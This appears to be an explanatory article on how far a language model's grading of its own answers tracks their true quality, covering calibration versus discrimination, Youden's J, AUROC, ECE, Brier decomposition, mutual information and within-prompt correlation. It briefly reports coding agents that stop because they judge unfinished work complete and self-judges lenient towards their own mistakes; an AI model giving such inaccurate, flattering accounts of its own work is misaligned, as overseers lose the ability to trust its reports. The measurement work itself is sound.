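# How much an AI model's judgement of its own output says about its true quality, and how to measure it

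## What self-evaluation is and what "calibration near zero" can mean

Self-evaluation is a language model's judgement of the quality or correctness of its own output. It requires only a second prompt that gives the model the question and its answer and asks for a grade. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, set the pattern for much of the later work. They had models built by the AI developer Anthropic answer trivia questions, arithmetic problems and programming tasks, and then asked each model how probable it was that its own answer was correct. The "self" in self-evaluation refers to where the answer came from, which the model may not know. In their set-up, the model has no way to tell text that it wrote from text that somebody else supplied.

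Developers use such grades to filter answers, for instance by keeping only those the model rates as more likely right than wrong. They also use them for abstention, or selective prediction, where the system withholds its least confident answers or hands them to a person or a stronger model. Coding agents, which write and run software over many steps, use self-evaluation to decide when to stop and what to report. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark where agents keep building on their own earlier code, agents usually stopped because they judged the work complete, with plenty of time left. Developers can also feed the grades back into the model. In *S3Gym*, Shi, Tao and colleagues (2026) had models play text-based games and score their own moves, then used the scores to shape what went into the model's memory or its next round of training.

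All of these uses assume that the grade carries information. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, point this out for abstention, routing questions between models and weighting the votes of several models. Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?*, identifies a related premise, that judging an answer is easier than producing one. This matters a lot in self-improvement, where a model's own signal replaces human judgement. According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), the quality of that signal limits how much the whole loop can achieve.

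### The forms a judgement takes

Suppose a model has named Canberra as the capital of Australia, or has written a longer piece of work. Its judgement can take any of these forms:

- A yes/no verdict: the model rereads "Canberra" and replies "correct".
- A stated percentage: the model writes "Canberra, 85%".
- P(True): the model reads "Is this answer true or false?" and puts a probability of 0.83 on "True" as the next word.
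- A score on a scale: the model gives its own essay 4 out of 5.
- A choice between two outputs: the model reads two of its solutions and picks the second.

Each form leaves the experimenter some decisions. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) collected percentages either in the same reply as the answer or in a second round of dialogue. It also let models choose from phrases ranging from "almost certain" to "almost no chance", and converted the phrases to numbers, once using a survey of 123 people and once using each phrase's accuracy on held-out questions. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) instead spaced its phrases evenly between 0 and 1. The same phrase can therefore stand for different probabilities in different papers. This changes how overconfident a model looks, but it doesn't change how the model ranked its answers,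 as long as the conversion keeps the phrases in order.

P(True) is a probability that the experimenter reads off the model's distribution over next words, rather than a percentage the model writes. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, adds up the probability of several spellings of "True" and compares it with the same sum for "False". Many commercial models don't give access to these probabilities, and Tian and colleagues got around this by asking repeatedly and counting the replies.

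Scales suit work that has no single right answer. In *AstroAlertBench* (2026), models classify astronomical events and then grade their own reasoning from 0 to 5 on three criteria. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026), a model predicts the ratings from 0 to 9 that another model will give its open-ended answer. It can predict these correctly even if the ratings misjudge the answer's quality. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) combines two forms of self-evaluation by having the model choose between two solutions and state its confidence from 0 to 100%.

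Two related measures are close to self-evaluation but not the same. Moran and Whiting mostly ask for a yes or no before the model has attempted the question, so the model judges its ability rather than an output. One confidence measure in Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, counts how many of 16 sampled answers to one question agree, without asking the model for a grade.

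### Judge, ground truth, labelled set, base rate

A judge is any model that grades outputs, whether its own or another model's. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) uses separate notation for the model that answers, the model that judges whether the answer is correct, and the reference answer supplied by the dataset. In self-evaluation, the same model both answers and judges.

Ground truth is the reference verdict on an output. It can come from an answer key, a software test, a proof checker or human experts. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, it comes from tests that the agent never sees, which are separate from the tests the agent writes and runs itself. Ground truth is often imperfect. Tian and colleagues had answer keys, but many correct answers differ from the key in wording, so they used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 to decide whether an answer matched. Errors in this matching count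 as errors of the judge under test.

A labelled set is a collection of outputs, each with both the judge's verdict and the ground truth. Many authors call this a "calibration set". For example, *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, uses a few human-labelled datasets "for calibration", that is, to estimate and correct a judge's bias.

The base rate is the share of outputs in the set that are actually correct. A high base rate can make a judge look accurate even if it catches no errors. If 95 of 100 answers are correct, a judge that accepts all of them is right 95% of the time. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) documents a milder case, in which a self-judge's overall accuracy is highest on easy school mathematics, even though it misses more than half of the wrong solutions there.

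### Two meanings of calibration

In the older and stricter sense, a model is calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct, and the same holds at every other confidence level. A clearer name for this is probability calibration. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, roughly the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, so a value near zero is good.

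In the looser sense of the word, a judgement is "calibrated" if correct outputs tend to get higher grades than incorrect ones. Moran and Whiting call this the discriminatory sense, as opposed to the frequency sense, and use the word that way throughout. "Discrimination" is a clearer name for it. If the relation between grade and correctness is near zero, the grade doesn't help separate correct outputs from incorrect ones.

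The two can occur together. If a model answers 100 questions, gets 80 right and gives every answer a confidence of 80%, its calibration error is zero, because exactly 80% of the answers at its only confidence level are correct. But its correct and wrong answers all have the same confidence, so a cut-off of 70% keeps all 100 answers and a cut-off of 90% keeps none. The table compares this hypothetical model with two others that have the same accuracy.

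| Imaginary model, 80 of 100 answers correct | Stated confidence | Average gap between confidence and accuracy | What filtering achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 80% on every answer | 0 | Nothing |
| Overconfident, sorts well | 99% on the 80 correct answers, 95% on the 20 wrong ones | About 0.2 | A cut-off of 97% keeps 80 answers, all correct |
| Calibrated, sorts well | 95% on 80 answers (76 correct), 20% on the other 20 (4 correct) | 0 | A cut-off of 50% keeps 80 answers, 95% of them correct |

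Anyone choosing by calibration error would rank the useless model above the overconfident one, which separates right from wrong perfectly.

Specialists already know this. Tian and colleagues note in a footnote that guessing at random between two options and claiming 50% confidence each time gives a perfect calibration error. Matta and colleagues give a short proof for a constant confidence of any size, and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the same example as its reason for also reporting a measure of discrimination. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) adds the reverse case, where the correct prediction gets the higher confidence but both numbers are far too high. A similar pattern appears in real data. In *Measurement Validity and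 Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), three confidence signals had nearly identical calibration errors, but one had more than double the resolution of another, meaning that accuracy varied far more across its confidence levels.

Anyone with a labelled set of questions can reproduce the constant model's perfect score by measuring a model's accuracy on the set and printing that number next to every answer. The score stays perfect only as long as the questions stay the same. On harder questions, where the model gets half right, the same "80%" is 30 points too high. Matta and colleagues argue more generally that calibration is a property of a model together with a set of questions, and that good calibration on the whole set doesn't guarantee good calibration on its parts.

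Good discrimination can also mislead. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) simulates a score that reflects only how hard the question is and ignores the answer. The score does well on both calibration and discrimination because easy questions get more correct answers. It would help a system decide which questions to pass to a person, but it would not help pick the best of ten answers to the same question, because all ten would get the same score.

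Papers add avoidable confusion by using "calibration gap" for different quantities. *AstroAlertBench* defines it as the mean self-score on correct answers minus the mean on incorrect ones, so a value near zero is bad. Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, defines it as the difference between accuracy and stated confidence, so a value near zero is good. A reader who sees "calibration near zero" in an abstract has to look up the definition to know whether the result is good or bad. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) sensibly avoids the word "calibration" for the most part when describing a result about ranking.

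Discrimination is what matters for most uses. Published results disagree enough to leave open when the relation between a model's judgement and the true quality of its output falls to near zero, and how to detect this. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) reports confidence that stays informative even where the model lacks the knowledge to answer, whereas in *FeatureArc*, whether an agent passed its own tests made little difference to whether it passed the hidden ones. A judge can also do worse than chance, as one small model did in Phalod's tests. Such a judge still provides information, because someone who knew about the reversal could flip its verdicts. Flipping doesn't help with an uninformative judge, whose verdicts have the same distribution for correct and incorrect outputs.

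### Three claims of "no information"

Papers that report that self-evaluation carries no information can mean quite different things by it.

One claim is that the judgement carries no information about which outputs are correct. This is the failure of discrimination just described, and testing for it requires a labelled set with both correct and incorrect outputs. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* comes close to making this claim about stated confidence. It reports that average confidence differed by half a percentage point between right and wrong decisions, though it also calls discrimination "partially real".

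Another claim is that a model's judgement of its own output carries no information about how far its stated confidence is off. Wang proves this as a theorem under the heading "Self-Evaluation Provides Zero Information". Suppose a model attaches "80%" to a thousand answers. In one possible world, 800 of them are correct and the calibration error is zero. In another, none are correct and the error is 0.8. The answers, the percentages and any further self-checks are identical in both worlds, because only the ground truth differs. A method that doesn't use the ground truth must therefore return the same estimate in both, however many self-checks it runs and however good the judge is. In at least one of the worlds, that estimate is wrong by 0.4 or more. Wang puts the general worst case at 0.5, which fits a model that always claims certainty and might be right every time or never.

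The theorem holds for worst cases, but the heading overstates it. The theorem assumes that nothing connects confidence to accuracy in advance, and someone who knows how the model did on similar questions last month already has labels of a sort. More importantly, the theorem doesn't limit discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In Wang's data from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, confidence predicted accuracy for all three models tested but mostly failed to predict the size of its own error. A model can therefore rank its answers well even if its users can't tell whether 80% confidence means 80% accuracy or 55%.

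The remaining claim, that better judging does not lead to later improvement, comes from the games in *S3Gym*. At each step, the model proposed a move and estimated the reward it would earn, while the benchmark hid the true reward. Shi and colleagues then tested whether stretches of play with more accurate self-scores preceded larger gains at the next evaluation. They found almost no correlation (about -0.01 or -0.02, depending on how they measured accuracy).

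A judge that is often right could still produce that result. A model may recognise a bad move in Minesweeper but then draw a lesson too general to use on the next board. Shi and colleagues describe several failures of this kind, in which the fault lies in what the model does after judging. Noise could also explain the result, because each evaluation consisted of only three episodes, and noisy scores would push even a real correlation towards zero.

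## Measures of how much a judgement says about true quality

### Verdicts of yes or no

The simplest way to measure discrimination is to sort labelled outputs into four groups by whether each is correct and whether the judge accepted it. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of the correct ones and 90% of the incorrect ones.

| | Correct answers | Incorrect answers | Total |
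|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| Judge rejects | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, here 72 out of 80, or 0.9. Specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects, here 2 out of 20, or 0.1. Raw agreement, which many papers report as the judge's accuracy, is the share of all answers where the verdict matches the truth, here 72 + 2 = 74 out of 100, or 0.74.

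This judge is of no use, despite its 74% agreement. Before any filtering, 80% of the answers were correct. The judge accepts 90 answers, of which 72 (80%) are correct, and rejects 10, of which 8 (also 80%) are correct. Accepting nine answers in ten at random would give the same table on average. A judge that accepts everything is just as useless, yet it reaches 80% agreement.

Youden's J exposes both of them:

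J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

Youden's J is the acceptance rate for correct answers minus the acceptance rate for incorrect ones. It is 0 both for the judge in the table (0.9 − 0.9) and for the judge that accepts everything (1 − 1). J ranges from −1, when every verdict is wrong, to 1, when every verdict is right.

Cohen's kappa, which researchers often use to compare human annotators, makes a different correction. It asks how far the observed agreement exceeds the agreement expected by chance:

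kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two raters would agree if each kept their own acceptance rate but their verdicts were independent. In the example, the judge accepts 90% of the answers and 80% are correct according to the answer key, so the two would agree on accepting 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the answers and on rejecting 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. The expected agreement is therefore 74%, the same as the judge's actual agreement, so kappa is 0.

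If the set contains both correct and incorrect answers, kappa and J are both zero when the judge's verdicts carry no information about correctness, and both positive when the judge does better than chance. Their sizes can differ a lot, however. A judge with a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.9 has a J of 0.8 whatever the base rate, but its kappa is 0.80 when half the answers are correct, 0.43 when 95% are correct and 0.14 when 99% are. Someone who saw only the 0.14 might discard a judge that catches nine errors in ten. The low kappa does reflect a real problem, though, because about 92% of this judge's rejections are false alarms when only 1% of answers are wrong.

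### Why J does not depend on the base rate

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for using J to choose a judge. They consider a developer who wants to compare several models by having a judge count how often each model's outputs pass a test or break a rule.

Their argument begins with the columns of the table above. Sensitivity uses only the column of correct answers, and specificity only the column of incorrect ones. If we add another 800 correct answers of the same kind, the judge will accept about 720 of them, so sensitivity stays at 0.9 and specificity doesn't change. But raw agreement is an average of the two rates weighted by the base rate, so it changes whenever the mix of answers does.

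J also has a direct meaning when the judge compares models. If a share x of a model's answers is correct, the judge will accept a share

y = (1 − specificity) + J × x

So J is the slope of the line that connects true accuracy to measured accuracy. When two models differ by 10 points in true accuracy, a judge with a J of 0.6 will show a difference of 6 points. With a J of 0 the line is flat. The judge in the first example would report a 90% pass rate for a model that gets everything right and for a model that gets everything wrong. (The same equation, solved for x, is the basis for correcting a judge's estimates.)

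The choice of measure can change which judge ranks higher. Collot and colleagues describe a real case in which two judges screened 1,000 responses, 83 of which broke a safety rule. The first judge caught 63 of the violations and raised 133 false alarms, while the second caught 47 and raised 69. The second judge has the higher raw agreement (90% to 85%) because so many of the responses were harmless, but the first has the higher Youden's J (0.61 to 0.49) because it caught more of the violations.

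Collot and colleagues call the judge with the higher J the better one. That's right for comparing models, but not for every purpose. That judge catches 16 more violations but also raises 64 more false alarms, and a team that has to check each alarm by hand may not want that trade. J gives one percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as one point of specificity, regardless of how many outputs each point represents or how serious each kind of error is. Collot and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and advise looking at the separate error rates too.

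They also ran a simulation of 100,000 scenarios, each with three invented judges and five invented models. In 75% of scenarios, choosing the judge by J found the one that ranked the models best, compared with 68% for raw agreement and 62% for F1, a popular score that ignores correctly rejected outputs. These gaps are probably not a good guide to practice, because the simulation drew the judges' error rates at random between 0 and 1, which made about half of the judges worse than chance.

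A more serious limit is that J is independent of the base rate only as long as the answers within each column remain of the same kind when the proportions change. In practice the two tend to change together. On harder questions a model makes more mistakes, and those mistakes may also be harder to spot, so a J measured on school arithmetic may not hold for research mathematics. Collot and colleagues assume that the judge's error rates are the same for all the models being compared, and they note that self-preference could violate this assumption. This is a central worry for self-evaluation, because a judge that is lenient towards its own mistakes has a lower specificity on its own outputs than on other models' outputs. J for self-evaluation must therefore be measured on the judge's own outputs.

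In real data, J can vary widely between tasks. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model used as a judge, had an average J of about 0.41 for predicting which of two chat responses people preferred and 0.05 for predicting whether code was correct. In a small labelled set, sampling error alone can easily exceed 0.05.

### Graded confidence

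Choosing a cut-off turns a percentage, a P(True) value or a score on a scale into a yes/no verdict. Each cut-off has its own sensitivity and specificity, and so its own J. A strict cut-off accepts few incorrect answers but rejects many correct ones, and a lenient one does the reverse. The ROC curve plots the share of correct answers accepted against the share of incorrect answers accepted, for every possible cut-off. J is the height of the curve above the diagonal at a given cut-off, and AUROC is the area under the curve.

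AUROC is also the chance that a randomly drawn correct output has a higher score than a randomly drawn incorrect one, with a tie counting as half. It is 1 if every correct output scores above every incorrect one, and 0.5 if the scores have the same distribution in both groups. When the judge gives only yes/no verdicts, AUROC equals (1 + J)/2, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. This average is called "balanced accuracy", and Collot and colleagues recommend reporting it because people are used to a scale from 0 to 1.

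AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't tell whether "80%" means 80%. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures that. One sorts the outputs into bins by stated confidence and computes

ECE = sum over bins of (share of outputs in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

The Brier score skips the bins. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one, so lower is better. Its main attraction is that it splits into three parts:

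Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability and resolution both use outputs grouped by stated confidence. Reliability is the average squared gap between a group's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between a group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, or base rate, so it is high when accuracy differs widely between groups. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, so it depends on the set of outputs and not on the judge.

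The previous section compared two models that each get 80 of 100 answers right. One gives every answer 80% confidence, while the other gives its correct answers 99% and its wrong answers 95%. The measures in this section give the following results for the two models.

| | Always 0.8 | 0.99 if correct, 0.95 if incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| ECE with one bin | 0 | 0.182 |
| ECE with two bins | 0 | 0.198 |
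| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.181 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.181 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.160 |
| Uncertainty | 0.160 | 0.160 |

The ECE of the second model depends on where the bins begin and end. With the usual ten bins of equal width, 0.95 and 0.99 both fall into the top one. The average confidence there is 0.982 and the accuracy is 0.8, so the ECE is 0.182. If each value has its own bin, the gaps are 0.01 for the 80 correct answers and 0.95 for the 20 wrong ones, and their weighted average gives an ECE of 0.198. Papers that bin differently can therefore report different ECEs for identical data.

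The useless constant model gets a better Brier score than the second model, 0.160 against 0.181. Splitting the score into its terms shows that the second model's only fault is poor reliability. Its resolution equals the uncertainty, which is the highest resolution possible on this set. A developer with a labelled set can correct the reliability in one step by reading "0.99" as 1 and "0.95" as 0, which reduces the Brier score to zero. No such remapping can fix the constant model, because it gives every answer the same score.

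A judge that does worse than chance has an AUROC below 0.5. If a model is more confident in the wrong answer in 70% of the pairs of one right and one wrong answer, its AUROC is 0.3, and reversing its scores raises this to 0.7. Likewise, a J of −0.4 becomes 0.4. The distance from 0.5 (or from 0, for J) therefore shows how informative the judgements are, whether or not they need reversing. A labelled set is needed to find out whether the scores are reversed, and the reversal must also hold on new questions. A value slightly below 0.5 in a small sample is more likely to be noise than a real reversal.

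A judge with an AUROC of exactly 0.5 can still be informative. If a judge gives every correct answer 0.7, half of the incorrect answers 0.5 and the other half 0.9, a correct answer outscores an incorrect one half the time, so the AUROC is 0.5. But anyone who knew this pattern could separate the correct answers from the incorrect ones perfectly by keeping only those scored 0.7.

### Mutual information

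Mutual information catches that case too, because it makes no assumption about which scores go with correct answers. It measures how much the judge's verdict reduces uncertainty about correctness, in bits. If half of all answers are correct, not knowing whether a particular answer is correct amounts to 1 bit of uncertainty. If 80% are correct, there is less to be unsure about, and the uncertainty (or entropy) is

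−0.8 × log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits

If 80 of 100 answers are correct, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.5 accepts 82, of which 72 are correct, and rejects 18, of which 8 are correct. An accepted answer then has an 88% chance of being correct, which leaves 0.53 bits of uncertainty. A rejected answer has a 44% chance, which leaves 0.99 bits. The weighted average is 0.62 bits, so the verdict removes about 0.10 of the original 0.72 bits, or roughly 15% of the uncertainty.

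The same judge has a J of 0.4 and a raw agreement of 82%, two percentage points above a judge that accepts everything. For the judge in the first table, 80% of accepted answers and 80% of rejected answers are correct, so the mutual information between verdict and correctness is 0.

Mutual information in bits depends on the base rate. If 95% of answers are correct, the judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.5 supplies only about 0.03 bits, because the entropy of correctness is only 0.29 bits. Dividing by this entropy removes most of the effect, and *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) uses the resulting ratio. It is 0 for an uninformative signal and 1 for a signal that fully determines whether each answer is correct.

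Cacioli applied it to four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which answered 8,000 factual questions at seven settings for randomness. The confidence signal was the average log-probability of the words in the answer, which isn't strictly self-evaluation, but the measure works the same way for any confidence score. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the ratio ranged from 0.15 to 0.30, while AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.85. Even with an AUROC of 0.85, confidence in this data supplied less than a third of the information needed to know which answers were right.

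Mutual information computed from a finite sample comes out too high because chance patterns look like information. Cacioli corrected for this by shuffling the confidence scores among the answers 2,000 times, computing the mutual information each time, and subtracting the average from the original value. Errors in marking the answers can also distort any measure in this section. In earlier versions of Cacioli's paper, the marking program missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, mostly because it failed to find the right name inside a longer sentence. After Cacioli corrected the marking, the model whose confidence had ranked as most informative dropped to third of four.

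### Type 2 d′ from research on human metacognition

Psychologists who study how well people judge their own answers separate type 1 performance (how well someone does the task) from type 2 performance (how well their confidence tracks their successes and failures). *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) applies these terms to language models. It calls discrimination "metacognitive sensitivity" and probability calibration "metacognitive calibration". According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), results on both vary with the task, the domain and the model.

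The simplest type 2 measure is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

type 2 d′ = z(share of correct answers given high confidence) − z(share of incorrect answers given high confidence)

Here z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.5, d′ is 1.28 − 0 = 1.28. For the useless judge that accepts 90% of everything, it is 1.28 − 1.28 = 0. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses this measure and treats values of 2.5 and above as near-perfect. A judge that correctly judges 90% of the correct answers and 90% of the incorrect ones reaches 2.56. The models in that study answered each question in one conversation and, in a separate one, said whether they knew the answer, so d′ there measures how well a model judges its knowledge rather than a particular output.

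Unlike J, type 2 d′ relies on the assumption that underlying confidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for correct answers and one for incorrect ones. If this holds, d′ is the same whether the judge is strict or lenient, whereas J changes. The assumption often fails for language models. Cacioli found that the curve for incorrect answers was 0.78 to 1.18 times as wide as the curve for correct ones, depending on the model. When the widths differ, d′ also changes with the cut-off.

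Type 2 performance is also hard to interpret because it tends to rise with type 1 performance. People who find a task easy usually find it easier to notice their mistakes too. Psychologists allow for this with a measure called meta-d′, which is the level of task ability at which an ideal observer would produce the person's confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by the person's actual ability shows how much of the available evidence they used in rating their confidence. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) applies meta-d′ to language models to see whether the design of the confidence scale matters.

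Meta-d′ doesn't suit most of the uses discussed here, though. It is defined for tasks with two possible responses, such as saying whether a faint signal was present, and a model answering an open question doesn't make that kind of choice. Cacioli used the ratio in earlier versions of the study but dropped it after realising that, on open questions, the calculation always gives a value near 1, whatever the model.

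### Scores for quality

Many outputs, such as essays and advice, are better or worse rather than right or wrong. The judge's verdict and the ground truth are then both scores, and the usual measure is the correlation r between them, which is 0 when they have no linear relation and 1 when they have a perfect positive one.

r depends heavily on which outputs are included. A score that reflects only how hard the request is, like the simulated one in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, can correlate well with quality over all responses and still be useless for choosing between responses to the same request. To test whether a judge can make that choice, one has to subtract each request's average from both the judge's scores and the quality scores, then correlate what is left.

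Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, did this on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models. Each prompt had four responses from versions of Meta's Llama models, and the judge scored each response separately from 0 to 100. Landesberg then let the judge choose the best of the four and compared the result with a random choice and a perfect one:

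share of possible gain = (quality of the judge's choice − quality of a random choice) / (quality of the best response − quality of a random choice)

The correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores was 0.47 over all responses, which many developers would accept, but 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. When choosing from four responses, the judge captured 21.0% of the possible gain and picked the best one 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random pick.

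Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The judge and the reference largely agreed about which prompts got good responses. That agreement raises the overall correlation but doesn't help anyone choose between responses to the same prompt. Ties made choosing harder, because the judge used only about 20 different scores and gave both responses the same score in 67% of same-prompt pairs.

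Landesberg also shows that if quality and scores follow normal distributions and there are no ties, the share of the possible gain equals the within-prompt correlation. The judge's weak correlation would have given 27%, but the judge achieved a somewhat smaller share.

The same pattern appeared in several other settings, some of them much smaller.

| Setting | r over all responses | r within a prompt | Share of possible gain |
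|---|---|---|---|
| Main benchmark, 5,000 prompts | 0.47 | 0.27 | 21.0% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as judge, 500 prompts | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B as judge, 500 prompts | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |
| Mathematics, right or wrong answers, 512 prompts | 0.38 | 0.30 | 30% |
| Four responses from one model, 24 prompts | 0.70 | 0.29 | 2.2% |

The last row is the closest to a model choosing among its own outputs, although a different model did the judging. In that row, an overall correlation of 0.70 came with almost no gain, but 24 prompts provide only weak evidence. The choice of test material can also produce a high overall correlation. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad response to each prompt in the main benchmark, the correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at telling similar responses apart.

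Recalibrating scores doesn't improve the choice of output if higher scores stay higher, because the ranking doesn't change. In Landesberg's test with five judges, this kind of recalibration raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left the share of the gain practically unchanged.

### What the reference scores were

These figures show how well the judge matched the reference scores, so the source of those scores matters. Landesberg calls them stored labels from an earlier stage of the project and doesn't say who or what produced them. A reader could easily assume they are human votes, since Chatbot Arena is known for collecting those.

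The reference scores for the 5,000 prompts probably came from another language model. The earlier paper by Landesberg and Narayan uses the same kinds of responses to prompts from the same source, and its reference scores came from OpenAI's GPT-5. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) reanalyses a public sample of that data and reports that its documentation also names GPT-5 as the source of the labels. If the same is true of the 5,000 prompts, the correlation of 0.47 measures agreement between two sets of model scores and does not directly measure agreement with what people would prefer.

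The sources also disagree about which model was the judge. Landesberg names GPT-5, run at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's output as repeatable as possible. Landesberg and Narayan say that this setting was not available for GPT-5, and that their judge was GPT-4.1-nano, a much smaller model. Sood also reports GPT-4.1-nano as the judge for the public sample. The scores in the main benchmark probably came from GPT-4.1-nano too, in which case the 21.0% applies to a small and cheap judge.

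Even so, a correlation over all outputs can be high when the judge is weak at choosing between responses. This follows from arithmetic, and the mathematics test shows the gap with answers that are objectively right or wrong. But the study can't provide a reliable estimate of how well a strong judge identifies the response that people would like best.

### Comparing two outputs directly

Showing the judge two responses together and asking which is better can reduce the signal lost to ties. When Landesberg tried this on 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and the share of the possible gain rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. In pairs where the separate scores had tied but the reference rated one response higher, the judge nearly always made a choice, and 78.5% of those choices were right. This suggests that the judge could detect differences that its separate scores didn't reflect.

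It is unclear which model was the judge, and this affects how to interpret the improvement. If the separate scores came from GPT-4.1-nano and the direct comparisons from GPT-5, part of the improvement would be due to a stronger judge. And if GPT-5 also produced the reference scores, it would have had an advantage in matching them.

A stricter test gave the opposite result, with separate scores doing better than pairwise comparisons. Landesberg had the judge compare all six possible pairs among four responses and pick the overall winner. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, on 100 prompts, this captured 12.3% of the possible gain, compared with 26.2% for separate scores. With GPT-5, on 40 prompts, it captured 68.6%, compared with 79.8%. The samples are small, but in each test the same model did both kinds of judging. GPT-5's separate scores also did almost four times as well here as the scores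 attributed to GPT-5 in the main benchmark.

Sood is more optimistic about using judges to compare responses than to score them. In the public sample, 61% of the judge's scores were exactly 0.85, so they were poor measurements. But when the judge gave different scores to two responses to the same prompt, the better response had the higher score in 22 of 26 cases. This overstates how well the judge compares responses, because one response was deliberately unhelpful in 18 of the 26 cases, and the judge got all 18 right. It was right in four of the other eight.

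### Which measure answers which question

A result near "no information" can look quite different depending on the measure. For some measures there is no single value that signals it.

| Measure | Question it answers | Value for an uninformative judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | How often does the verdict match the truth? | No fixed value: 74% and 80% in the examples above |
| Sensitivity and specificity | How does the judge treat correct outputs, and how does it treat incorrect ones? | They add up to 1 |
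| Youden's J | How much more often does the judge accept correct outputs than incorrect ones? | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | How far does agreement exceed chance at this base rate? | 0 |
| AUROC | Do correct outputs get higher scores than incorrect ones? | 0.5, though an unusual judge can score 0.5 and still be informative |
| ECE | Does stated confidence match accuracy? | No fixed value: it can be 0 |
| Brier score | How far are the confidence values from the outcomes? | No fixed value: at best it equals the uncertainty term |
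| Resolution | Does accuracy differ between confidence levels? | 0 |
| Mutual information | How much does the verdict reduce uncertainty about correctness? | 0 bits |
| Type 2 d′ | How far apart are the confidence levels of correct and incorrect answers? | 0 |
| Correlation over all outputs | Do scores follow quality across the whole set? | 0, but a judge that can't choose between responses to one prompt may score well above 0 |
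| Correlation within a prompt | Do scores follow quality among responses to the same prompt? | 0 |
| Share of possible gain | How much does choosing by the judge's scores improve the result? | 0% |

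## How to build a test against ground truth

Every measure in the previous section needs a labelled set. Building one and testing a judge on it takes six steps:

1. Choose outputs of the model under test, on the kind of task where its grades will matter, with enough incorrect outputs among them.
2. Find out which outputs are correct, using a source that the judge cannot see.
3. Fix the prompt, the form of the verdict and any cut-off, then collect the judge's verdicts.
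4. Run simpler predictors of correctness, such as answer length, on the same outputs.
5. Compute J, AUROC or another measure that suits the use, with a confidence interval.
6. Repeat all of this for each model and each type of task.

Pooling results from different tasks can make a useless judge look informative. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of the answers on an easy task and 50% on a hard one, whether or not they are correct. If 90 of 100 easy answers and 30 of 100 hard answers are correct, J is 0 on each task. But pooling the two tasks gives a J of 0.28, because most of the correct answers come from the easy task and most of the incorrect ones from the hard task.

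### Choosing the outputs

According to Collot and colleagues, the set should ideally contain equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs. This is hard to arrange because nobody knows which outputs are incorrect until they are labelled, and discarding surplus correct ones wastes labels.

The proportions don't have to match real use, because J doesn't depend on the base rate. *From blue November to broader diagnosis* (Silveira, Rocha and colleagues, 2025), a paper on prostate cancer screening, points out that, for the same reason, a study of a medical test can recruit any number of sick and healthy people. Measures that depend on the base rate, such as the share of accepted outputs that are correct, still need the real proportions.

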